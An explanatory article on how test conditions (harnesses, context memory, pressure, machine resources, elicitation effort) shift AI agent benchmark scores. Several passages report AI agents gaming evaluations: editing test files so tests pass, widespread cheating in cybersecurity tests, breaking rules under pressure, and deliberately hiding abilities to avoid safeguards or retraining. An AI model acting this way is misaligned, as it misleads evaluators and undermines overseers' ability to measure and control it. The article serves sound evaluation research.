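# Why the same AI model scores differently as an agent: memory, pressure and other test conditions

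## What an agent score measures

An AI agent is a language model working inside a program that lets it take actions such as opening files, running commands, searching the web and filling in forms. The *model* is the trained network, which receives text and returns text. The program around it, called a *harness* or often a *scaffold*, supplies instructions, carries out the model's requests, keeps the history and ends the run. Evaluators test an agent on a *benchmark*, a set of tasks with a rule for marking each one, and usually publish the *pass rate*, the share of tasks it solved. Leaderboards tend to show that percentage beside the model's name without naming the harness.

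The same model can earn very different percentages. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another on the same set of puzzle games, with no retraining in between.

### One task from start to finish

In an invented example, a small firm's invoicing program prints wrong totals, and an agent has to repair it so that it passes a set of hidden tests. The program stores all amounts in cents, but this is stated only in one line of the project's readme file and not in the task description.

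Before the model acts, the harness assembles the context, which is the text the model will read: general instructions, the task, a list of tools, and later the history of the run. Someone chose each part of this text. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two harnesses that evaluators use to test the same kind of skill with tools. One has a prompt of about 200 words that fixes only the format of the output. The other has a prompt of about 2,000 words, with worked examples and a procedure for planning and replanning. Any help the longer prompt gives appears in the published score as the model's own ability.

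The model then replies, perhaps with some private reasoning and a request to open the readme. By this point the evaluator has chosen how much the model may reason, how random its word choices are, and which company's servers run it. Zhu and colleagues point out that a prompt that runs normally through one provider can trigger another's content filter, and a blocked request looks the same in the results as a failure by the agent.

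Next the harness turns the model's text into a command. If the text contains a stray comma, a strict parser records a failed call, while a lenient one repairs the comma and continues. The command runs on whichever machine the test uses, and the harness adds the result to the history, either in full or shortened. Then the loop starts again with a new context.

An agent's attempt at a task ends when it submits its work or reaches a limit. The limit may be a number of steps, a *token budget* (tokens are the pieces of words that models read and write), or an amount of time. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) allowed its medical agents an hour per task. An agent that runs out of time a minute before reaching the answer usually scores zero, the same as an agent that never understood the question.

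The last step is grading. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent's report from the outcome. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the grader should check whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Even a careful check depends on someone's view of what the task was. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for example, failed one flight-booking problem as written because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better.

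The evaluator's choices along this route, together with the machine and the limits, are the *test conditions*: everything about a run except the model and the tasks. Wang and colleagues give the loop a formal definition, in which a harness consists of three procedures. In simplified notation:

```
context       = build(state)
action        = model(context)
result, state = update(state, action)
repeat until stop(state)
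```

The state holds the history, the files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. `build`, `update` and `stop` belong to the harness, though some harnesses also call the model inside `update` to write summaries. One line belongs to the model, and its output is drawn at random, so two runs with identical settings can diverge at the first step. The model never reads the state directly. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the model keeps nothing from one step to the next beyond what the harness puts back into the context.

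The invoicing agent can score differently on two runs with identical model weights. In the first run, it opens the readme at step 3, reads that amounts are in cents, and then reads a lot of code. By step 40 the history exceeds the space available, so the harness drops the oldest text, including the readme. The model then writes a repair that treats the amounts as whole euros, the tests fail, and the agent scores 0. In the second run, the harness replaces the old text with a summary that happens to include "amounts are in cents". The repair passes, and the agent scores 1.

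### Memory, and the other kind of memory

The model lost the clue in the first run because it can read only a limited amount of text at once. This text is its *context window*, measured in tokens. Harnesses manage memory within a task in different ways. When the history grows too long, a harness may use *truncation*, which drops the oldest text, or *compaction*, which replaces older text with a summary. Some harnesses discard the model's private reasoning after each step, while others use *retained reasoning*, which keeps it available for later steps.

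*Persistent memory* is stored information that an agent carries from one task or session to another. Suppose the invoicing agent saves a note that this firm records amounts in cents, then reads the note next week when it repairs the firm's payroll program. A customer may want this, but it makes the result on the second task depend on whether the agent did the first one beforehand. An evaluator who wipes the agent's notes between tasks is therefore running a different test from one who leaves them in place.

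Neither has anything to do with a computer's working memory, or RAM, which limits what programs the machine can run. But RAM is also a test condition. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six allowances of machine resources. The pass rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than with the strictest allowance. Some of the extra resources only prevented crashes, but above about three times the recommended allowance, they began to let the agent solve problems in ways that tighter limits had prevented. On one statistical task, some models start by installing large data-science libraries, and under a tight cap the machine runs out of RAM before the agent has written any code. Other models do the mathematics with the standard library, so the cap doesn't affect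 them. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now uses the method from Anthropic's study to calibrate time, processor and RAM limits.

### Pressure from words, from limits and from impossible goals

Test conditions can also make the consequences of failing or stopping seem worse. Researchers call this *pressure*, and they use the word for situations that have little else in common.

Sometimes the pressure consists only of words, such as a message that the client will sue unless the totals are right by noon, which does not change the invoicing program itself. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, describe this kind of pressure as "linguistic, immediate, and static". *PropensityBench* (2025) sorts its pressure messages into six categories, including deadlines, dwindling resources, and threats to restrict the agent's own functions or autonomy. Evaluators need to distinguish a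 message about dwindling resources from an actual cut in resources.

Actual limits work without anyone raising their voice. Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, model the pressure on an agent as a ratio:

pressure = σ( (work still required ÷ resources remaining) × urgency from the user )

Here σ is a curve that represents how sensitive a given model is. The ratio rises during a run, even if the user stays polite, because every error adds to the work still required and every step uses up resources. The three researchers offer this as a conceptual sketch and warn against computing numbers from it. The sketch also doesn't distinguish between two effects of a tight limit. A limit can end the run before the work is done, which lowers any agent's score, however calmly it behaves. A limit that the model knows about can also change its behaviour, for instance by leading it to skip a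 safety check. Only the second effect is pressure in the behavioural sense. An evaluator could separate the two by enforcing a limit that the model cannot see, or by announcing one and never enforcing it.

Some tests set goals that no agent can meet within the rules. Jiang and Tang forbid air travel, then give the agent a request to arrive by a time that only a flight could make. No valid plan exists, so the right response is to refuse and explain why. A grader that checks only for a completed trip will fail an agent that keeps the rule and pass one that breaks it. Jiang and colleagues therefore use two measures. The first counts both a justified refusal and a completed trip towards reaching the goal, and the second records how many of the rules the agent followed.

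Jiang and Tang define pressure as a property of the agent's situation and explicitly say it is not a psychological state, so none of this requires the model to feel anything.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

An agent's test score mixes its ability to do something (its *capability*) with its tendency to do it (its *propensity*). For example, an agent that books a forbidden flight may still be capable of refusing.

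In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability when there is some set of conditions in which it would reliably succeed if it "tried". By "tried" they mean only that the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task. They test for this by changing the input and checking how the output responds. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything will get 23 + 34 right, but if 23 is changed to 24 it will still answer 57, which shows that it was not adding. On this account, the invoicing agent's failure under truncation doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill, because the model has the skill if it would reliably succeed under even one other set of conditions.

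Put their conditional into the arithmetic of a pass rate and the mixture is plain:

P(pass) = P(tries) × P(pass if it tries) + P(does not try) × P(pass if it does not try)

Suppose one agent attempts 60 out of 100 tasks and solves 54, refusing or giving up on the rest, while another attempts all 100 and also solves 54. Both score 54%, so the score doesn't show that the first agent solved 90% of the tasks it attempted and the second only 54%.

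The last term of the formula often isn't zero, because an agent can earn the score by a *shortcut*, also called reward hacking. For example, it might edit the test file so that the tests always pass. Shortcuts can also inflate a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were shortcuts, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported that the measurement depended heavily on how its staff detected and treated cheating attempts. The score therefore depends on the agent's tendency to take shortcuts and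 the evaluator's decision about how to score them, as well as on the agent's ability.

Propensities also affect success differently from capabilities. More ability does not normally hurt, so the standard model of test results assumes that the chance of success rises steadily with ability θ, as σ(a(θ − b)), where b is the difficulty of the question, a sets how steeply the curve rises, and σ here is the S-shaped logistic function. With a tendency, too much can be as bad as too little. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies two such curves, one rising at the lower edge of an acceptable band and one falling at the upper edge. One of its questions offers $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance, or $500 with a 1% chance. The middle option is worth $15 on average and the others $10 and $5, so a reckless model and a timid one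 can both get it wrong even if their arithmetic is right. When the team pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other, they predicted success better from capability and propensity together than from either alone. Because evaluators can shift a tendency this way, part of propensity's effect on a score comes from the test conditions.

### The score as a function

An agent's score can be written as S(M, T, C), where M is the model, T the tasks and C the conditions. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) use a similar expression with separate symbols for the harness and the scorer, both of which are part of C here. They criticize leaderboards because readers take a score from one fixed configuration to be a property of M.

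Suppose two laboratories publish scores for two models, each with its own tasks and conditions. The gap between them splits exactly into two parts:

S(M₁, T₁, C₁) − S(M₂, T₂, C₂) = [S(M₁, T₁, C₁) − S(M₂, T₁, C₁)] + [S(M₂, T₁, C₁) − S(M₂, T₂, C₂)]

In the first bracket, only the model changes, while in the second, the model is the same but the tasks and conditions change. If T and C match across the two tests, the second bracket is zero and the whole gap comes from the models. If they don't, the reader knows only the total, not the size of each bracket. For example, the first model might lead 60 to 50 even though the second would have scored 63 in the first laboratory's set-up. The difference between the models would then be −3, and the difference due to the set-up would be +13.

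Matching C is necessary, but scores still vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of real software bugs and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. S is better understood as an average over *reruns*, with nothing changed between them. The result also holds only for the C that both models shared, because a condition may help one model more than another. Statisticians call this an *interaction*.

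A high score may also come from the shared harness rather than the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues examined a data-retrieval benchmark whose harness retried failed requests, fetched each page of results, removed duplicates and submitted the answer. Claude and Kimi, which come from unrelated laboratories, both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

### Which conditions to choose

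People who accept that algebra still disagree about what C should be. Harding and Sharadin hold that identical conditions are not automatically fair, because the same prompt can hamper one model and suit another. They would look for the conditions in which each model does best, which is a form of *elicitation*, an evaluator's effort to draw out what a model can do. OpenAI has a similar view of claims about capability, and treats a low score as a measurement failure if a better harness would have brought the ability out. For comparisons between models, Zhu and colleagues would instead fix the harness and the environment for everyone, as engineers fix the airflow in a wind tunnel, and accept that these conditions differ from real use. Zhang, Xu and colleagues hold that, given what evaluators now disclose, a score is well defined only as a property of the agent, model and harness together.

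How to interpret the invoicing agent's zero depends on what the score is for. If a score should describe the most a model can do, the zero is a measurement error, and the evaluator should have kept the readme. If it should compare models under equal conditions, the zero is valid, provided that every other model lost its early text too. For a firm about to buy the agent with its harness, the zero is the relevant score.

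## The case for testing the most a model can do

The invoicing agent failed when its harness dropped the readme and passed when a summary preserved one line of it. Evaluators who want to measure the most a model can do would count the pass and set the failure aside, because a genuine pass proves that the model can do the task under at least one set of conditions, while a failure rules out only the conditions of that run. A different prompt or tool might have worked.

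Write S*(M, T) for the largest share of tasks T that model M could genuinely solve under any conditions. Whatever conditions C the evaluator happened to choose,

S(M, T, C) ≤ S*(M, T)

because a maximum cannot be smaller than one of its own candidates. The score is therefore a *lower bound*: the model can do at least this well. Since S is an average over reruns, one lucky run can still land above it.

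Testing the most a model can do matters most for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a power company's network. If the evaluator underestimates the model, its developer may release it without safeguards, and an attacker may be the first to discover what it can do. An overestimate leads to unneeded safeguards, which the developer can later remove. Someone who thinks missing a dangerous ability is 50 times as bad as a false alarm should act as though the model has the ability once the probability passes 1 in 51, or about 2%.

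A thorough test can reveal much more ability than a casual one. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper on elicitation (methods for drawing out hidden abilities), notes that people have repeatedly found new abilities in models, sometimes long after release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

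### METR's 2024 guidelines

In March 2024 METR published an example procedure for estimating what a model could do with a moderate amount of extra work. METR gave three reasons for not testing the model only as delivered. Thieves or laboratory staff might retrain it, users of a popular model will try many prompts and tools, and a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the test tasks without removing the underlying ability.

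The evaluator starts with basic elicitation, which means training the model to follow instructions and use tools, then giving it the best harness available. The harness includes at least step-by-step reasoning, a command line, and some way to handle tasks too long for the context window. If several versions of the model or harness exist, the evaluator uses the one that scores highest.

Next the evaluator runs the agent on a development set separate from the test set, reads the failures and sorts them by how easy they would be to fix.

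| Failure | Fix | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix works on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count as a pass |
| Real | No obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a technical concept | Leave as a failure |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix here may do harm elsewhere | The agent checks every step and runs out of tokens | Treat as spurious, or leave whatever the development work did not cure |

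METR's guidelines classify a failure involving lost text as spurious if a bug truncated the instructions, real if the model had difficulty compressing a long task into the context window, and a tradeoff if the harness omitted old text and lost important information. The invoicing agent's lost readme is closest to a tradeoff. The guidelines offer two ways to treat tradeoffs, so one careful evaluator could score the transcript 0 and another could score it 1.

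Counting a failed run as a pass also changes what the score means. If the agent never repaired the invoices, the recorded pass is a forecast that it would have done so after an easy fix. METR intended this, to spare evaluators from doing all the elicitation themselves. But these forecasts can be too high, so a score that includes them is no longer strictly a lower bound.

Work on the development set ends when the evaluator has dealt with every spurious failure and all the major types of failure. If new types keep appearing as the evaluator fixes old ones, work can also end once the five most important causes are fixed. The evaluator then runs the test set and looks for warning signs. A development score far above the test score suggests the harness fits the development tasks too closely. A total score that falls after the evaluator discards or repeats "faulty" runs suggests gaming, since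 METR says this discretion should never lower the score.

METR recommended that evaluators explain in the final report why each imperfect test run failed, and state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. It suggested checking that statement later by having another team try. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

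### From guesses to shared practice

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, treats the search for a better set-up as an experiment. Researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot, and report the methods that failed along with those that worked. The institute's checklist also includes practical steps, such as fixing egregious failures and trying every prompting technique that might help. AISI admits that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

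For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI staff went through 6,390 agent transcripts and found refusals and faulty tool use, among other problems. A pass rate alone would not distinguish either of these from a lack of skill.

In July 2026, institutes from ten governments completed their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The Network formally excludes agent evaluations from the document but says the practices apply to many of them. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that later guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

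The Network recommends scoring every model's output by the same rules, while letting prompts and settings vary if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Evaluators should record the settings they tried and discarded, so that outsiders can judge whether the final choice was fair. If the aim is instead to learn how a model performs in ordinary use, the Network says evaluators should draw out its abilities only as far as that question requires, rather than to the maximum.

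### When a pass is not genuine

The lower-bound argument fails if the agent passes without doing the task. An agent that finds the answer file, or a model that saw the solution in training, can score above S*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for such shortcuts attempted them in cybersecurity tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

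Strong elicitation can make this worse, because internet access and extra tools also give the agent more ways to cheat. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and says that, to its knowledge, they include no successful cheating. Evaluators can also overcorrect. METR warned that they could lower an alarming score by dismissing successes as spurious. It wanted specific evidence of suspected memorisation, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution.

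A model might also underperform deliberately. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) warns that a model that recognises an attempt to elicit dangerous abilities may hide them to avoid safeguards or retraining, which would widen the gap between its score and S*. METR suggested that evaluators check their procedure on a model trained to hide its abilities until it sees a password, to find out whether they can recover its full score without the password.

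### A search with no natural end

When a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, someone convinced that it is dangerous can always say that the evaluator should have tried harder, and no number of failed tests can refute this. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists adequate elicitation among the assumptions that regulators should make developers state and defend, and argues that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. METR's guidelines acknowledge that another team might try 100 strategies and find a large gain within a week, so they require evaluators to vouch only that no known approach would predictably work.

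A better reply is to give up on S* and aim for a score that an evaluator can reach. This is S_E, the best genuine score that a searcher can obtain with effort E, where E matches the effort available to the people whose use of the model is in question. AISI considers how attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. For METR, E should include retraining if outsiders could obtain the model's weights, but retraining matters much less if there are strong guarantees against theft.

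In practice this can mean removing protections that ordinary users face. In an evaluation it described in August 2026, AISI gave the models open internet access, as a capable human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. On 28 July its security monitoring flagged data leaving one of the testing systems through Tor, an anonymity network. Evaluators who give an agent the conditions a capable attacker would have also need to contain what it does.

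Even with E fixed, testers have to decide when to stop. METR (2026) notes that a raw score is adequate where more resources barely change it. Where more resources still raise the score, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds for token budgets, the score should be reported with the budget used. A score that has levelled off with more tokens may still rise with a new harness, so AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends testing again when new harnesses or elicitation methods appear.

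Evaluators can also write down their stopping rule before they see any results, a practice called preregistration. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for this, and the Network calls it best practice. Without such a rule, a developer who hopes for a low score on a dangerous ability can stop testing early.

### Tuning on the test

Searching for the best setup can also push the score too high. Suppose that ten harnesses are equally good and an evaluator measures each once, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. On average, the best of the ten results will be about 3 points above the harnesses' true score through luck alone, and an evaluator who publishes it will overstate the score by that much. A prompt can also come to fit quirks of the test tasks, in which case the gain recurs on reruns but disappears on new tasks.

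In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had AI models improve a harness under a fixed budget. The models could request up to 100 evaluations on development tasks and 100 on validation tasks, then had to nominate one version for a hidden test. A harness can also become too specific to the model it was tuned with. When the researchers ran the nominated versions with two models that had not been used in the search, only part of the gain remained.

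In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started with a minimal harness, a single command-line tool, and let an automated system revise it on Terminal-Bench 2.1. When the system had access to the tests and the harness was tuned and scored on the same 89 tasks, the average pass rate across three models rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. When the system tuned the harness on 45 tasks, chose a version using 10 others and was scored on the remaining 34, the average was 63.2% both before and after. With 34 tasks, each task changes a run's score by nearly 3 points, so the experiment could have missed a small real gain.

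Their other comparison is harder to dismiss. The revision process ran each task five times, once with each version of the harness, and 79.0% of tasks passed at least once. With five attempts on the original harness, 82.0% did, so much of the apparent improvement from revising the harness may have come from the extra attempts.

Yet the same researchers found that revising the harness helped a great deal on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. When the agent could rewrite its own memory, skills and tools while it played, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with the same allowance of 2,000 actions. The agent got its feedback from the game, as any player would, and the aim was to do well on that game rather than build a harness for others. An evaluator who kept the original harness would have badly underestimated the model. These results don't justify giving up the search for such gains,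 though the risk of over-tuning is a reason to check them on fresh evidence.

The usual check is to keep some tasks out of the search. The Network suggests exploring with 2 to 5 items, tuning on about 70–80% of the rest, and keeping 20–30% for the final score. It calls tuning on the reported items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) finds that some recent methods for improving harnesses still make this mistake.

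Holding tasks back makes the final score less precise because it is based on fewer tasks. The Network's percentages would leave 18 to 27 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks for the final score. For a model that solves about 60% of tasks, the standard error would be 9 to 12 points, more than enough to hide the gains that Wang and colleagues were looking for. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items usually matters more.

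Held-out tasks also don't reveal a flaw shared by every task in a benchmark. If the answers are always in a predictable place, a harness that exploits this will do just as well on the held-out tasks. *Bad Genius* (2026) therefore proposes changing the test protocol but not the underlying tasks, then measuring how much of the gain remains.

Tuning a harness can raise a model's average score while narrowing the range of tasks it can solve. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares success on one attempt with pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. On new kinds of data, a tuned text-classification harness slightly improved single-attempt scores on two datasets, but with 64 attempts it scored lower than the untuned harness on every dataset. An evaluator who wants to find everything a model can do should therefore keep the untuned harness as well and count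 a task if either version genuinely solves it.

### Unequal effort

A laboratory that spends a month on its own model and an afternoon on a rival's may report valid lower bounds on what both can do, but these don't show which model is better, because the rival's might have scored higher with the same care. The starting harness also matters, since Ursekar and colleagues found that weak harnesses gained far more from tuning than strong ones. One model solved 24.1% of their Terminal-Bench tasks with the deliberately simple starting harness and 60.7% with opencode, an existing harness that they ran unmodified.

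Evaluators can give each model the same starting harness, number of trials and token allowance, but a developer who knows how its own model behaves will still get more from each trial. This is acceptable for a regulator deciding whether one model is too dangerous to release, because the decision depends only on the lower bound of that model's ability. But a buyer choosing between two models needs to know how much their abilities differ, which cannot be worked out from two lower bounds.

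## The case for testing every model under the same conditions

A buyer can compare two models directly by giving both the same tasks, harness, limits and machine. The gap between the scores then won't depend on how each developer's engineers set up their own tests.

When developers choose their own test conditions, their choices affect how the models rank. Suppose two models would score the same in any given harness. One developer has ten engineers tune a harness for its model and gains 8 points, while the other has one engineer and gains 2. The published table shows a 6-point lead, and most readers will credit it to the model. The table is then partly a ranking of set-ups and the effort put into them, and a developer who wants a higher place may find it cheaper to hire engineers than to train a better model.

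The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, tests models under the same conditions for its public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes testing every model on 731 coding tasks with Terminus-2, a bare harness that provides a command line and no specialised tools.

### How far scores drift apart

Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, identified where scores for the same model diverge. It measured some of these differences and took others from developers.

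| What changed | Model and test | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and randomness of word choice | gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a science quiz | 74% to 80% |
| Harness | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs | Up to 11% |
| Harness | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15% |
| Interface for sending requests | OpenAI's interfaces on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 3% |
| Interface for sending requests | MiniMax's interfaces on tau-bench, simulated customer service | 23 points |

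The difference in the first row may be due to chance alone. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Differences on agent tests are harder to attribute to chance, because a new harness brings new tools as well as a new prompt. Epoch found that the harness matters most for weaker models.

Any company can host a model with public weights, and the choice of host can also affect the model's score. Epoch sent the same questions to the same models through different hosts, holding everything else constant. Some hosts cut answers short, and others rejected requests when busy. The setting for how much gpt-oss should reason did not reach Amazon Bedrock, so low, medium and high effort all scored the same there. Epoch also found that hosts served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. People most want to rank newly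 released models, and an evaluator who uses the same harness for every model could still rank a new one too low because of its host.

Evaluators don't always run the same tasks either. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, but OpenAI ran only 477 of them when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. Epoch AI ran 484, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A model that solves 334 of 477 problems scores 70%. On all 500 it could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

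Epoch advises using a standard harness to compare models and a leading commercial product, such as Claude Code, to find out what the best agents can do. It warns that an evaluator who customises the harness for each model risks tuning to the test.

### METR's shared harnesses

METR measures most of its time horizons with two harnesses that it uses for models from any developer. The first, ReAct, runs a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. The second, Triframe, adds steps before every action. One copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the highest-rated one.

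Some readers doubted these measurements because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into their own coding products. METR (2026) therefore compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. To judge whether the differences were real, it resampled the results at random many times and recalculated the time horizons, a method called *bootstrapping*. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favoured Triframe, the general-purpose harness, but the difference was not statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed its result.

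The comparison counters the claim that METR's harnesses badly underestimate these two models, but it could have missed a moderate difference. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from under three hours to about twelve. The products were also tested without the people who normally check in on them. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

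A shared harness has to stay the same over time as well as across models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, which AISI had developed, and also expanded its task set from 170 to 228. To separate the two changes, METR compared five models' results on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o's estimated time horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. In a task-by-task comparison, only GPT-4o's and o3's scores differed significantly, and both models had done better in Vivaria. Comparing those two models' Vivaria scores with new models' Inspect scores would have slightly understated progress.

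METR concluded that most of the revisions came from the new tasks and random variation, and only a small share from the software. It had to run models again to reach that conclusion, and it re-estimated just 14 of its 33. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the harness. METR's trend line from 2019 therefore still combines results from different conditions. Mistakes in the analysis are easier to correct. According to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR found one in March 2026 and could recalculate from runs it already had.

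### Holding the machine constant

Two evaluators can follow the same written specification and still run different tests. Anthropic discovered this while preparing to run Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its scores did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of its tasks were failing because of machine errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. This led Anthropic to run the experiment with six resource settings that it published in February 2026.

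Each task runs in a *container*, a sealed-off compartment of a larger computer. The software that manages containers reserves some RAM for the task (the *guaranteed allocation*) and kills the container if it uses more than a set amount (the *hard limit*). Terminal-Bench recommended one RAM figure per task, and Anthropic had used it for both settings. If the figure was 4 GB, the task had 4 GB reserved, and its container was killed if it went even slightly over, however briefly. The official leaderboard ran on another company's machines, which let containers exceed the figure temporarily.

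Three of the six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all, show the pattern:

| Hard limit | Tasks lost to machine errors | Pass rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the specification | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points higher |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

At three times the specification, the pass rate rose slightly, but chance alone would produce a rise at least as large about 40% of the time. Most of the runs that had crashed under strict enforcement would have failed anyway.

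Above that level, the error rate fell by another 1.6 points, but the pass rate rose by almost 4, so more than half of the gain must have come from something other than the drop in errors. Agents could now start resource-intensive processes and run test suites that needed a lot of memory. One task that benefited was compiling CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language.

The effect of extra memory depends on the benchmark. When Anthropic gave agents five times the usual RAM on 227 SWE-bench problems, which need less memory, the pass rate rose by only 1.54 percentage points. Outside evaluators also can't control some conditions. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, though they did not measure this formally.

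Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both RAM figures for each task and set them close enough together that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. This check needs many runs, because a large real difference can be mistaken for noise in a small experiment. Anthropic also advises readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 points until evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

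### When equal conditions favour one model

The main objection to fixed conditions is that they can still favour one model, as the matched RAM limit did on the statistical task. A shared harness can do the same. METR's preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Using one harness for both would probably have handicapped the model it suited less. Developers make this worse when they train a model to work in their own product. Zhu and colleagues argue that running a rival's model in such a product measures how well it copes with software built for another model. But a neutral harness may also be unfair to a model trained to use a particular set of tools.

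An evaluator can respond by fixing a set of harnesses in advance instead of a single one. Call the set H. The evaluator tries each model in every harness in H on some development tasks, picks the best one for that model, and then scores the model on separate test tasks:

h*(M) = the harness h in H with the highest S(M, T_dev, h)

reported score = S(M, T_test, h*(M))

Every model gets the same choice of harnesses and the same number of trials, so a developer cannot gain an advantage by spending more. METR's current procedure is close to this. METR selects a harness from ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code, Codex and others using a small development set, then runs each task in a larger test set six times. It also makes small repairs for each model along the way, so the score still depends partly on the evaluator's judgement. The set of harnesses can also be biased if most of them happen to suit one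 developer's models, and adding a harness requires another round of development runs for every model.

### Separating the tasks from the software

A fixed set of harnesses is practical only if each harness can run every benchmark. Many benchmarks now tie their tasks to their own prompts, memory format and rules for reading the model's commands. Zhu and colleagues propose that benchmark designers instead supply instructions, tools and an environment. Each instruction must have a success test that a computer can apply. Designers must specify what inputs each tool takes and what it changes, and the environment must be solvable and reset to exactly the same state for each run.

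For the invoicing agent, the benchmark would supply the request to fix the totals, the commands for reading and editing files, and a copy of the project with its hidden tests. A separate standard harness would control how the history is presented, what is dropped when it grows too long, and whether a stray comma is tolerated. Zhu and colleagues suggest using smolagents, an existing general-purpose harness, as the reference version.

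Any such standard will become outdated; Epoch, for example, significantly upgraded its own SWE-bench harness in February 2026. Zhu and colleagues would number each release of the standard, label every score with its release number and refuse to compare scores across releases, as people who test graphics processors already do when the supporting hardware or drivers change. Researchers would propose and debate revisions in public so that no single group's preferences determined the standard.

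Zhu later built a version with another team. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven benchmarks into one shared harness, kept each benchmark's own definition of success, and tested 15 models in more than 400,000 runs. Some scores rose and others fell. On one set of database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, apparently because the original software had often failed to read the model's commands. On a safety benchmark, the share of Llama-3.1-70B's interactions counted as safe fell from 31.2% to 21.0%. The researchers suspect that failed commands had previously stopped the agent before it could do anything unsafe.

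One of their results is awkward for anyone who hopes that a shared harness will settle which model is better. It comes from the retail tasks in tau-bench, where the agent serves a simulated shop's customers:

| Model | Original software | UniACE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |

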